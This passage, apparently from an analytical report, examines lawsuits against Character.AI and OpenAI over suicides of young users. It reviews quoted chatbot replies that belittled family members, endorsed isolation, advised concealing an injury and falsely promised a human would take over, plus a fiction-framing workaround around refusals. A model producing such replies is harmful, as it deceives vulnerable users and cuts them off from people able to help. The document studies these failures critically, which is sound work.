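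Even if the habit came from the model, ratings may not have caused it. Teenagers often complain about their parents online and strangers agree with them, so a model trained on such text could easily do the same. The legal complaint attributes the sycophancy to "over-emphasizing preference alignment", meaning too much training toward what users prefer, but elsewhere compares the replies to the outrage on forums and social media. It also accuses the company of putting long conversations ahead of safety, but only the first of these claims is about training on preferences.

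Little is known about how Character.AI trained its models. The company has described them as "built and trained from the ground up with conversation in mind". Blockchain News, summarizing a company post in November 2025, reported that its Kaiju models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning based on user feedback. *Character.AI*, a set of independent notes by lin-guanguo, lists star ratings and users' edits to messages as the learning signals, but describes the company's technical disclosure as minimal.

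If these second-hand accounts are right, Character.AI trained on signals from users, which makes ratings a possible cause. But neither account identifies the model that J.F. or Sewell used in 2023, or what kind of reply the feedback rewarded. Blockchain News describes the feedback as part of a safety process, so it could have made the replies milder. The evidence is weaker than for Chai, whose researchers published what their reward model predicted and how it changed users' behavior.

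If users could rewrite a character's messages, a screenshot doesn't prove that the model wrote every word in it. The Texas plaintiffs state that they didn't edit their screenshots, but their statement doesn't cover changes J.F. could have made in the app. There is no sign that he made any, and the company's records would probably show whether he did.

Those records could also help separate the explanations. Engineers could send J.F.'s messages to the 2023 model with the definition each character's creator wrote and again with a blank one, then repeat this with a version from before any training on feedback. If the blank character also disparaged his parents, the creators' definitions wouldn't be needed to explain the behavior. If the earlier version disparaged them just as often, training on feedback wouldn't be needed to explain it either.

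### The court cases and the bankruptcy

In the Florida suit, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google argued that the characters' messages were speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive, much like dialogue in a video game. They also argued that the app wasn't a "product", so the law on defective products didn't apply. Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders, added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. After the Texas suit, Google's spokesman told Michigan Public (2024) that user safety was "a top concern for us". The founders didn't respond to requests for comment.

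In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported. The allegations only had to make a plausible case if true, so Garcia did not yet have to prove that the app contributed to Sewell's death.

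Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words that a model strings together should count. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticized her analysis as cursory. Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

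Her ruling on when the app counts as a product may matter more for the behavior in J.F.'s chats. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a tracker based on court dockets, quotes her as treating the app as a product where the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly such a defect. A message calling a boy's parents useless looks more like an expression, although a lawyer could argue that a model that reliably produces such messages is defective. Conway didn't have to decide this, because those messages were in the Texas case.

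On January 7, 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case. Law360 reported that the settlement covered several suits over injuries to underage users, and it also listed that report under the Texas case.

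The final dismissals didn't come until October 15 for Garcia and October 21 for the Texas case, according to Moen's tracker. Both were "with prejudice", so the families can't bring the same claims again. The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't on the docket. Companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so we can't infer from the agreements who would have won.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in the same month. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. The lawsuits probably contributed, and Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging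 ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes a wave of them. But the bankruptcy doesn't show that the claims in those suits are true, because a company can go bankrupt over unproven claims, and this one also spent heavily on its technology.

The Texas case is closed, so no trial will make the company hand over the rest of J.F.'s chats or explain how it trained the model behind them.

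## Claiming to be the only one who understands: Raine v. OpenAI

The Character.AI families settled before trial, but a case against OpenAI over another teenager's death is still open. Matthew and Maria Raine filed their *Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood him and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

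### From homework to secrets

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Over the next two months he also asked about driving rules, jiu-jitsu and the degree he would need to become a doctor.

Late that fall, he asked why he felt lonely, anxious and unable to be happy. ChatGPT explained what emotional numbness is and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. His parents object that it didn't suggest a mental health professional. ChatGPT could easily have added that a parent or doctor would want to know, even though one message like this isn't an emergency.

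At that point, Adam had support that a chatbot could crowd out. When ChatGPT asked what still mattered to him, he said he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives turned out.

In December, he wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life. His parents allege that ChatGPT treated this as a common way to feel in control, and that it began answering questions about methods in January. He told it about three suicide attempts between March 22 and March 27, and he died on April 11, 2025.

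After the first attempt, Adam wrote that only ChatGPT knew. ChatGPT thanked him for his trust and said there was something "both deeply human and deeply heartbreaking" about being the only one to carry that truth. It was repeating Adam's claim, which was accurate as far as it could tell. But a friend who learned such a secret would try to involve someone else, and ChatGPT doesn't do that in the part of the reply that the lawyers quote.

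### What ChatGPT wrote about his family

In an undated exchange, Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him but had "only met the version of you you let him see". It said that it had "seen it all" and was still his friend.

Adam had named two confidants, and ChatGPT told him that one of them, his brother, barely knew him. The reasoning was also poor. If his brother knew only what Adam let him see, Adam could tell him more, and ChatGPT likewise knew only what Adam typed. ChatGPT could have used the same observation to bring the brothers closer: "I'm glad you have him. He can't respond to things he hasn't heard. What's the first thing you'd want him to know?"

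On March 24, Adam had a visible injury from an attempt and asked whether anyone would notice it. ChatGPT answered that someone who knew him well might ask questions, and told him how to hide it. Adam then tried to let his mother see the injury without saying anything. He reported that she didn't react. ChatGPT wrote that his pain wasn't visible to "the one person who should be paying attention", and added, "You're not invisible to me."

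Both replies made it less likely that his mother would help. The first showed him how to keep the injury from her, and the second treated her silence as a failure to care. ChatGPT couldn't know whether she had seen the mark, or had seen it without realizing what it was. It also compared itself favorably with her, although she could have driven him to a hospital. It could have written, "That must have hurt. She may not have seen it, or not known what it was. Please go back and tell her in words. If you can't, call or text 988 now, and I'll help you work out what to say." (The number is the US crisis line.)

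Three days later, a few hours after telling ChatGPT about another attempt, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to confide in her about it for now.

This is the plainest advice in the excerpts against turning to another person. Some teenagers are right not to confide in a parent, and the lawyers don't quote what Adam wrote about the talk. But if ChatGPT had reason to think his mother was the wrong person to tell, it should have immediately helped him choose another adult. So soon after an attempt, telling nobody was far more dangerous than another difficult conversation.

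A few minutes later, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

Adam was indirectly asking for rescue, and anyone in the house could have found the sign he wanted to leave. Read charitably, the first half of the reply was an attempt to get him to use words instead of a dangerous object. But ChatGPT then offered the chat as the place to be seen, where no one could step in to stop him. A safe reply would have supported his wish to be stopped: "You want someone to stop you, so please wake someone up right now. Give them what you were going to leave out, and tell them what it's for."

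ChatGPT then wrote that if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, they could think through who might be safest, and added, "Or we can keep it just here, just us." The offer to help him choose someone is a referral, though a weak one. The added sentence presents secrecy as an equally good choice to a boy who had told ChatGPT about an attempt that same day.

Months after naming his family as his reason for living, Adam wrote on April 10 that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT called this "a quiet truth no one around you ever quite understood". It told him he didn't owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter.

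In these excerpts, ChatGPT comes close to saying "only I understand you." It claims to know Adam better than his brother does, implies that nobody has truly seen him before, and says that nobody around him understood. It had no way to check any of this. None of the four chatbots in the INTIMA test went this far, but each was answering a single message, whereas Adam had been confiding in ChatGPT for months.

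### The counts in the complaint

The lawyers also give figures for Adam's use of ChatGPT from September 2024 to April 2025.

| What they counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages that scored above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages that scored above 90% | 23 |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |
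| Conversations that touched on mental health | 67% |

The lawyers attribute the figures to OpenAI's systems but don't say who did the counting. Adam's parents found the chats on his devices after his death, and OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm, so the lawyers could have scored the chats themselves. If they did, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, not necessarily what it knew while Adam was alive.

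The flags aren't very precise either. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, and the software scored a photograph from Adam's last night at 0%, though any person would have found it alarming.

ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but we can't tell from that ratio alone whether it kept pushing the subject. A reply that names a suicide hotline presumably counts as a mention, and ChatGPT usually writes at greater length than its users. If it gave 100 referrals and used the word twice in each, they would account for 200 of the 1,275 mentions, or 16%, so referrals probably explain only a small part of the total. We'd need to read the rest to know whether ChatGPT was encouraging him, discouraging him or answering his questions.

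Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. This shows that Adam's condition was getting worse and that OpenAI had the means to notice, but not that he was turning to other people less. Measuring that would require counting how often he asked a relative or friend for help each month.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. The company called Adam's death "a tragedy" and said that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times.

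His parents' own account supports part of this. When Adam wrote that he was going to act that night, ChatGPT answered each message with what their lawyers call "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". At other times it gave him crisis resources or suggested medical attention. His parents object that it then continued the conversation.

OpenAI also argues that Adam was at serious risk long before he used ChatGPT. He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years, and his parents' lawyers quote him as saying he had felt this way since he was about 11. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT didn't start those thoughts, but it could still have made them worse or kept him from getting help. His parents allege that the product's defects were a "substantial factor" in his death, which doesn't require them to be the only cause.

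OpenAI also says that other people missed chances to help. In the days and weeks before his death, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted "with cries for help, which he said were ignored", according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). If he kept approaching people, ChatGPT hadn't cut him off from them, which weakens his parents' claim that it had isolated him.

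But the only evidence OpenAI cites for this is what Adam told ChatGPT. One of those cries for help may have been his silent attempt to show his mother the injury. If so, OpenAI is describing as a missed chance the same moment his parents cite as an example of ChatGPT turning him against her. They could both be right, since his mother may have missed the sign and ChatGPT may then have made it harder for him to try again.

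*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also attributed Adam's actions to his misuse of the product in its defense. The company says he broke ChatGPT's terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18 and forbid getting around its safety measures.

His parents' lawyers quote an exchange that partly supports this. ChatGPT at first resisted a question about methods and provided crisis resources, but it answered after Adam wrote that he was building a character. The lawyers reply that ChatGPT had taught him this workaround by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. They also say its memory had recorded that he was 16.

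Misuse could explain why ChatGPT answered some dangerous questions. It's a much weaker explanation for what ChatGPT wrote about Adam's brother and mother, because in those excerpts Adam was only describing his life.

According to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Whether the law covers text that a company's own model writes is a difficult question. OpenAI also said the excerpts "require more context" and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them.

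### How both accounts can be true

ChatGPT may have both given Adam more than 100 referrals and discouraged him from turning to his family. The lawyers quote about five discouraging replies. If those were the only ones, referrals would outnumber them by at least 20 to 1.

But that ratio is weak evidence of their effects. A hotline number probably has little influence the fortieth time a chatbot gives it to someone. A reply that arrives while a boy is deciding whether to tell his mother about his pain could determine what he does next.

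The parents' selection of messages could also mislead. By their count, Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages on some days. If a chatbot wrote 10,000 replies to someone and only one in 1,000 was terrible, a lawyer could still quote ten terrible replies. Ten such replies to a suicidal teenager would be a serious failure, but they wouldn't show that ChatGPT "systematically worked to isolate" him, as the complaint alleges.

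The two sides may be counting some of the same replies. OpenAI could reasonably count the offer to think through who might be safest as a referral to trusted people, while Raine's parents quote it because it ends with "just us".

OpenAI has also described how both kinds of reply could appear in one log. The *First Amended Complaint*, which updates the parents' allegations, quotes a post OpenAI published on the day they sued. The company wrote that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages may eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

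The lawyers cite a test that fits this description. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when each request was a single message, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, and the test didn't cover advice about family.

OpenAI's total is also hard to judge without knowing how often Adam needed a referral. If there were 100 referrals and each answered a different flagged message, about 73% of the 377 flagged messages got none. But OpenAI says there were more than 100, and one referral can be enough for several messages sent within a few minutes. OpenAI may also have counted very different replies as referrals, from an automatic hotline number to an offer to help him talk to his father.

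Researchers could settle much of this with the complete log. They could take every message in which Adam mentioned a relative, friend or clinician, and label ChatGPT's reply as encouraging contact, discouraging it or neither. If, out of 200 such replies, 150 encouraged contact and five discouraged it, the excerpts would be rare failures. If 60 encouraged it and 60 discouraged it, the excerpts would reflect a habit. The dates would show whether ChatGPT discouraged contact more often as the conversations grew longer.

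The log would also include the words the lawyers omitted from the reply about the sign in Adam's room. Their quotation has an ellipsis between the request that he not leave the sign out and the offer to make the chat the first place where someone sees him. If the missing words told him to wake his parents, the reply would look very different.

The excerpts don't show Adam agreeing that he should keep things from his mother. Minutes after getting that advice, he still wanted someone to find the sign and stop him. By contrast, J.F., the boy in the Texas case, answered "You're right" when a character told him that his parents wouldn't care.

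Even a complete log couldn't show whether his mother saw the injury, or whether he would have told her about his attempts if ChatGPT had encouraged him to. Her testimony and his brother's could help answer the first question, but the second may never be answered with certainty.

### Engagement, instructions or ratings

Adam's parents say OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people engaged, with a memory of personal details, a humanlike manner and constant validation. As evidence, they quote the company's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI wrote that about the April 2025 update, which came out after he died, so the admission doesn't cover the versions he used.

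The amended complaint adds a different explanation, based on OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT's behavior. His parents allege that the company used to require ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 replaced this with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, they say, OpenAI told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations" instead of listing self-harm as prohibited content.

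A model that followed the May instruction could easily promise Adam that it wasn't going anywhere, even if no user had ever given such a reply a thumbs-up. But the instruction doesn't explain why ChatGPT compared itself with his brother, because ChatGPT could have made Adam feel heard without belittling anyone. Training on ratings may have encouraged the comparison, since some lonely people may like being told that the chatbot knows them best. ChatGPT may also have been imitating the many stories and messages in which people say this to each other. OpenAI's training records would be the best evidence for testing these explanations.

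His parents also point out that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February change. His crisis deepened over the same months, which could explain the increase on its own.

### The coordinated California cases

The lawsuit is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which brings similar suits against OpenAI from several California counties before one judge. In *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court approved coordination for 12 cases, including the suits over the deaths of Adam, Zane Shamblin and Joseph Ceccanti.

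OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine opposed it. The order doesn't give his reasons, but coordination delayed his case. OpenAI had already answered his complaint when Murphy put all 12 cases on hold until a new judge took over. During the hold, neither side could file motions about evidence or challenge the other's pleadings.

The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the first eight cases involved the same product and "even version", but that is only loosely true because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o. Even Adam's excerpts may come from more than one version, since the March update arrived in the last weeks of his life. To show that training caused particular replies, the families will have to establish which version produced them.

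Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August 2026, he approved a team of four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member committee to represent the families, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then Microsoft was also a defendant. Schulman warned the lawyers not to duplicate work or let disagreements cause delays.

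Some other cases against OpenAI can proceed without waiting for this one. In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar state case because deciding the state case might not resolve the federal one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had argued the two were too similar. The suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October are also in other courts.

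The California group has kept growing. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, filed four more suits with other lawyers in October and expected them to join the group. By December 1 there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, he describes Mathias as religious and a peacemaker among his friends. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users two months before Mathias died, so a newer model probably wrote the replies he got in his last weeks. If his father's allegations are correct,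 retiring GPT-4o didn't solve the whole problem.

The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. If OpenAI wins this point, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

In the Florida case against Character.AI, Judge Conway distinguished an app's defects from the ideas it expresses, but that distinction doesn't bind a California court. If Schulman adopted it, the easiest argument for Adam's parents would be that ChatGPT was defective because it didn't end dangerous conversations or alert anyone. The reply about his brother would be harder to present as a defect, even though it is more central to their claim that ChatGPT displaced his family.

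There appears to be no ruling on this question yet, and no trial date for Adam's case.

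## Approving of withdrawal from family and friends: Shamblin v. OpenAI

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas, mostly stopped answering his family about seven weeks before he died by suicide on July 25, 2025, whereas Adam Raine was still trying to reach people in his last weeks. Shamblin's parents, Kirk and Alicia, allege that ChatGPT approved of his silence and then encouraged his death. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on November 6, 2025, the same day as the suit over Joseph Ceccanti's death, and both cases are now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, they were the first plaintiffs to accuse the company of manslaughter, though as a civil claim, not a criminal charge.

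The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026) includes all of Zane's last conversation with ChatGPT, but only excerpts from the months before. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed that conversation and excerpts from thousands of other pages for their CNN article, *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*. Nearly everything ChatGPT wrote about his family comes from the excerpts, so most of the evidence on withdrawal consists of selected passages rather than full conversations.

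### From homework to a friend called Byte

Zane began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for computer science homework. That November, when he asked it how it was going, it answered that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. He didn't use it when he went home for Christmas.

In January 2024, Shamblin wrote that he struggled with overthinking and had been putting off finding a therapist, although his father had offered to help. ChatGPT answered that it was cool that his dad was supportive, asked what worried him about therapy, and suggested what he could say to a therapist. This was a good referral, and it treated his father as an ally. It came from a model older than GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't release until that May.

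By the end of 2024, ChatGPT was writing to Zane in his own slang, and he called it Byte. His parents blame GPT-4o's humanlike style and its memory of earlier chats. But at Thanksgiving he was withdrawn and rarely smiled, and in December a doctor prescribed antidepressants. That was about five months before the earliest reply the lawyers quote that criticizes his family. He had also considered suicide in high school. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarizes the suit as claiming that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his death. The dates make the claim about his illness hard to prove. It's more plausible that he was already ill and that ChatGPT made it easier for him to avoid people who could help.

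In May 2025, he sent ChatGPT a photograph because he disliked his body. It told him he looked strong, and he replied that he felt "a lot better with the reassurance". A user might well give such a reply a thumbs-up, though the excerpts don't show whether he did.

Zane also spent most of his chatbot time on a service other than ChatGPT. His parents' lawyers write that he used AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day, and CNN repeated this. In the transcript, Zane says he spent those hours on "one chat site", and his later messages make clear that this was the other service, where he wrote role-play stories. He told ChatGPT that he would rather live through those stories than leave his apartment. If chatbots took hours he would otherwise have spent with people, most of those hours probably went to a product the lawsuit doesn't name.

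### What he had said about his family

On May 31, Zane told ChatGPT that he hadn't applied for any jobs since finishing his master's degree and didn't want his family to find out. His mother had just called about openings at his uncle's company, and before he picked up, he caught himself running through a "panicked checklist" of things he might have done wrong. He asked ChatGPT for relatable feedback, and it told him his body remembered "the old tone, the judgment, the eggshells".

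Zane had already given a simpler reason for panicking, which was that he was hiding something about jobs and his mother was calling about one. ChatGPT instead attributed his panic to a history of harsh treatment. His parents' lawyers write that nothing in his earlier chats suggested problems at home. They also quote affectionate texts, including one from that year's Mother's Day thanking his mother for being a "constant presence." These texts don't prove that his parents never judged him, and ChatGPT may not have seen them, but it still had little basis for its claim. It could have written, "That sounds stressful when you're hiding the job situation. Do you think she'd be angry, or would she want to help?"

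Two days later, he wrote that for about two months he hadn't gone a day without thinking about suicide. ChatGPT mentioned the 988 crisis line twice in a conversation of almost four hours, and also assured him that it noticed him and wasn't going anywhere.

### The reply about his mother's birthday

Zane stopped answering his parents' calls on June 4. In earlier years he had always called his mother on her birthday, June 9. He told ChatGPT that he felt guilty because his phone was still on Do Not Disturb and he hadn't even texted her.

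ChatGPT answered, "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a calendar said 'birthday'". This treats calling his mother as an obligation. In the excerpts, Zane hadn't said he owed her anything. He had said he felt guilty, probably because he loved her and knew she would notice. Even without an obligation, people call their mothers because they miss them or want to make them happy, and the reply left out both reasons.

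ChatGPT then acknowledged that he felt guilty but told him that he also felt "real", and that this mattered more than "any forced text". It was treating his discomfort as a sign that he was being honest with himself, and a birthday message as a kind of lie. Guilt can be misplaced, but his suggested that he still cared about the relationship and was unhappy about neglecting it.

The reply then advised him to contact her only when he decided to, and "not when guilt tricks you into performance". This advice had a perverse effect for Zane, although it sounds respectful of his independence and a person with a manipulative parent might need to hear it. He felt guilty whenever he thought about his silence, so the advice ruled out writing at exactly the times he was most inclined to. Each missed call would also give him more to feel guilty about. People with depression often don't feel ready to see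 anyone, so waiting to feel ready could mean waiting until he recovered, with less help in recovering.

In the quoted parts, ChatGPT didn't mention how Zane's mother might feel. Cheng and colleagues found the same omission in flattering replies about quarrels, though he wasn't quarreling with her.

A better reply would have separated the birthday from the jobs: "You feel bad because you love her. You don't have to explain anything about work today. 'Happy birthday, Mom, I love you' is enough. Want to send that now?" Given what he had written a week earlier, it should also have asked whether he was safe and who else knew how bad things were.

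### Ignored calls and a police visit

By mid-June, Zane had stopped answering his siblings too. His roommate was out of town, and his parents could see that his phone's location hadn't changed for days. When the battery died, they asked the police to check on him. He called his parents while the officers were there, which was the last time they heard his voice.

He told ChatGPT that his mother had said something about not sleeping and that his father had asked if he knew they loved him. ChatGPT praised him for calling but added that he "didn't owe them that". It described the police visit as "violating" and said that what came next was up to him, not "what your dad needs to hear to sleep". Having police break down his door must have been frightening, and it was reasonable to say so. But his parents had sent them because they were afraid he was dead, which ChatGPT could have pointed out just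 as sympathetically.

The next morning he had more messages from his parents, and ChatGPT told him, "you don't owe them immediacy." He texted his father that he would call when he was ready, and ChatGPT told him he was "killin it." His parents' lawyers describe this as praise for not reconnecting. It could also have been praise for answering at all, since a short text was more than his father had been getting.

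The June 21 reply is harder to defend. Zane wrote that his father was calling and that he had let the phone ring. ChatGPT called this a "power move" and said he was "just not letting them schedule your healing arc". It also claimed that his father, who was calling to find out whether Zane was all right, was trying to "control the narrative". After that reply, Zane would have had to see answering the phone as a defeat.

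On June 26, Zane suggested that being cut off was making his suicidal thoughts worse. He also mentioned his grandparents, whom he planned to live with when his lease ended the next month. ChatGPT described their calls and texts as "quiet pressure" and told him he wasn't cold for seeing their love without feeling ready to act on it.

ChatGPT once encouraged contact during these weeks. On July 4, Zane wrote that he hadn't answered his siblings, that his grandmother had texted him "please", and that his sister had opened an account on the chat service Discord to reach him. ChatGPT offered to help him write one short message, "a light tap on the window", and said it might mean something to them even if it didn't to him. This was good advice because it made the task small and considered his family's feelings. But ChatGPT also called his isolation a "lifeboat". The excerpts don't show whether he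 sent anything.

Kuznia and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged Zane to break off contact with his family. The quoted replies are a little milder. Most approve of his not answering yet, and none tells him to cut his family off for good. He had also put his phone on Do Not Disturb before ChatGPT commented on it, so except when it invented the "eggshells", ChatGPT was supporting a withdrawal he had already begun. The replies could still do harm, because telling someone who is ill and avoiding everyone each day that he needn't answer today can have the same result as telling him never to answer.

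The excerpts also contain much less about friends than about family. In the last conversation, ChatGPT recalled that Shamblin had been avoiding his family but still trying to "hold it together for friends", and he seems to have kept playing games online. So the excerpts don't show that ChatGPT turned him against his friends.

### Other people in the last conversation

The last conversation began at 11:36 p.m. on July 24 and lasted just over four and a half hours. Zane said early on that he knew people were rooting for him. His aunt had driven to his apartment after he went a month without answering texts.

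ChatGPT called her visit "love in motion" and told him he was still "somebody's person". This was kind and true, and ChatGPT could naturally have suggested calling her next. Instead, it said he wasn't wrong for handling things his own way, and that he had someone with him even if it was only "pixels and vibes". When he said he had interacted more with AI than with people that month, ChatGPT called this a "lifeline".

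By shortly after midnight, Shamblin had made clear that he intended to kill himself. Over the next four hours, ChatGPT never suggested that he contact a relative, a friend or a crisis line. When he mentioned that he had left a list of phone numbers for whoever found him, ChatGPT called the list a kindness, when it could have asked him to call someone on it.

Late in the night, Zane wrote that he would miss his younger brother's graduation. ChatGPT answered that missing it "ain't failure. it's just timing." His parents' lawyers say he was trying to talk himself out of suicide. The transcript is less clear, because he was explaining that he had just emailed his brother a password. In either case, he was thinking of a brother he loved and a graduation he would have wanted to see, and ChatGPT told him that missing it was all right.

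At 4:08 a.m., ChatGPT began sending a standard message that said a trained human would take over, but no human was coming. It sent this five times in two minutes and included the 988 number once, less than three minutes before Zane's final message. ChatGPT answered that final message with a farewell. It had sent a similar message about a human taking over on July 4, and when Zane asked whether it could really do that, it said it couldn't. A promise like this may be worse than no referral, because a person who believes it has a reason to wait instead of calling someone.

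OpenAI told CNN that this was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it was reviewing the lawsuit. The company said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognize distress, calm conversations down and guide people toward real-world support. The statement didn't address what ChatGPT had written about Shamblin's family, and the update came more than two months after his death.

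Among other things, Zane's parents want a court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide and alert an emergency contact. Ending the conversation would take away the chatbot's support without bringing in anyone else's. With an alert, his parents or roommate might have learned that he was in danger while there was still time to help, though some people would probably stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them.

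### Telling a sound limit from withdrawal

Suppose a woman's father shouts at her whenever she answers the phone, so she decides to speak to him only on Sundays. She asks a chatbot whether it's cruel to ignore his texts until then. "You don't owe him immediacy" would be good advice, but ChatGPT told Zane almost exactly the same thing on June 18. A reviewer who saw only that reply couldn't tell whether it was sent to her or to Zane.

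The chatbot has a version of the same problem, because it has only the daughter's account of her father. She could leave out the shouting or exaggerate it. But much of the evidence for depressive withdrawal is about the user, who can provide it directly. Four questions help to tell the two apart.

| Question | Suggests a considered limit | Suggests depressive withdrawal | Zane by June 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
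| How long will it last? | A set period, or set times for contact | The silence grows and has no planned end | Over two weeks, broken by one call during the police visit and one text |
| What is the reason? | Something the other person did | Shame, exhaustion or fear of disappointing people | He hadn't applied for jobs and was hiding it |
| Are there signs of illness? | Daily life goes on much as before | Low mood, thoughts of death, giving up ordinary activities | Daily thoughts of suicide for two months |
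| Who else is left? | Friends, a partner or other relatives | The person is avoiding them too | He wasn't answering his siblings, though he still played games online |

Nearly all the answers for Zane support the same conclusion. On May 31 he had told ChatGPT the reason for his silence, and on June 2 he had told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents' lawyers say one conversation ran from May 31 to July 4, so ChatGPT may have had much of this in the same thread. It didn't need his father's account to recognize that Zane was in danger.

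The answers to these questions won't always agree. Someone who escapes a violent family may be depressed, have no friends nearby and never want to speak to the family again. The reason for leaving then matters more than the other three answers, and pushing the person to return would be dangerous. But the answers still show that the person lacks someone else to turn to.

A chatbot also doesn't have to diagnose the user before it replies. It could write, "You don't have to call your dad today. Who would you feel OK answering?" The woman who takes calls on Sundays could name a friend and move on. Zane might have named his grandmother or his roommate, or he might have said nobody, which would have been a reason to worry and to help him reach someone that day. The question would take the woman a few seconds to answer, whereas approving of Zane's silence could cut him off from one of the last people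 still trying to reach him.

Developers could test for this by giving a model Zane's June 18 message, first alone and then after his messages about jobs and suicide. If the model gives the same breezy approval both times, the earlier messages aren't affecting its response.

### Later suits

Two complaints from June 2026 partly resemble this one. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o told Lines it was his moment "to step out, to detach" on the day he attempted suicide. That could mean detaching from life rather than from people, so it's a less certain example than the replies about Zane's unanswered calls. But Lines survived and is suing on his own behalf, so unlike Zane, he can say whether ChatGPT changed how he treated his friends and family.

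The other suit concerns Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025. Her mother alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT assured Alice it would "sit in the darkness" with her while her family had no idea how badly she was suffering. With that phrase, ChatGPT offered Alice company without telling her to avoid anyone. The phrase resembles what ChatGPT wrote to Zane about always being there, but not what it wrote about his father.

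Three suits from October 2026 are weaker evidence of a pattern. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that ChatGPT made Mathias Habib, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works dependent on it, and that Hill and Works developed psychosis. But its announcement quotes no replies about ignoring or avoiding relatives or friends, and people can become dependent on a chatbot, or delusional, without the chatbot approving of their withdrawal from others.

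## Not sending users to clinicians: the Ceccanti and Peralta cases

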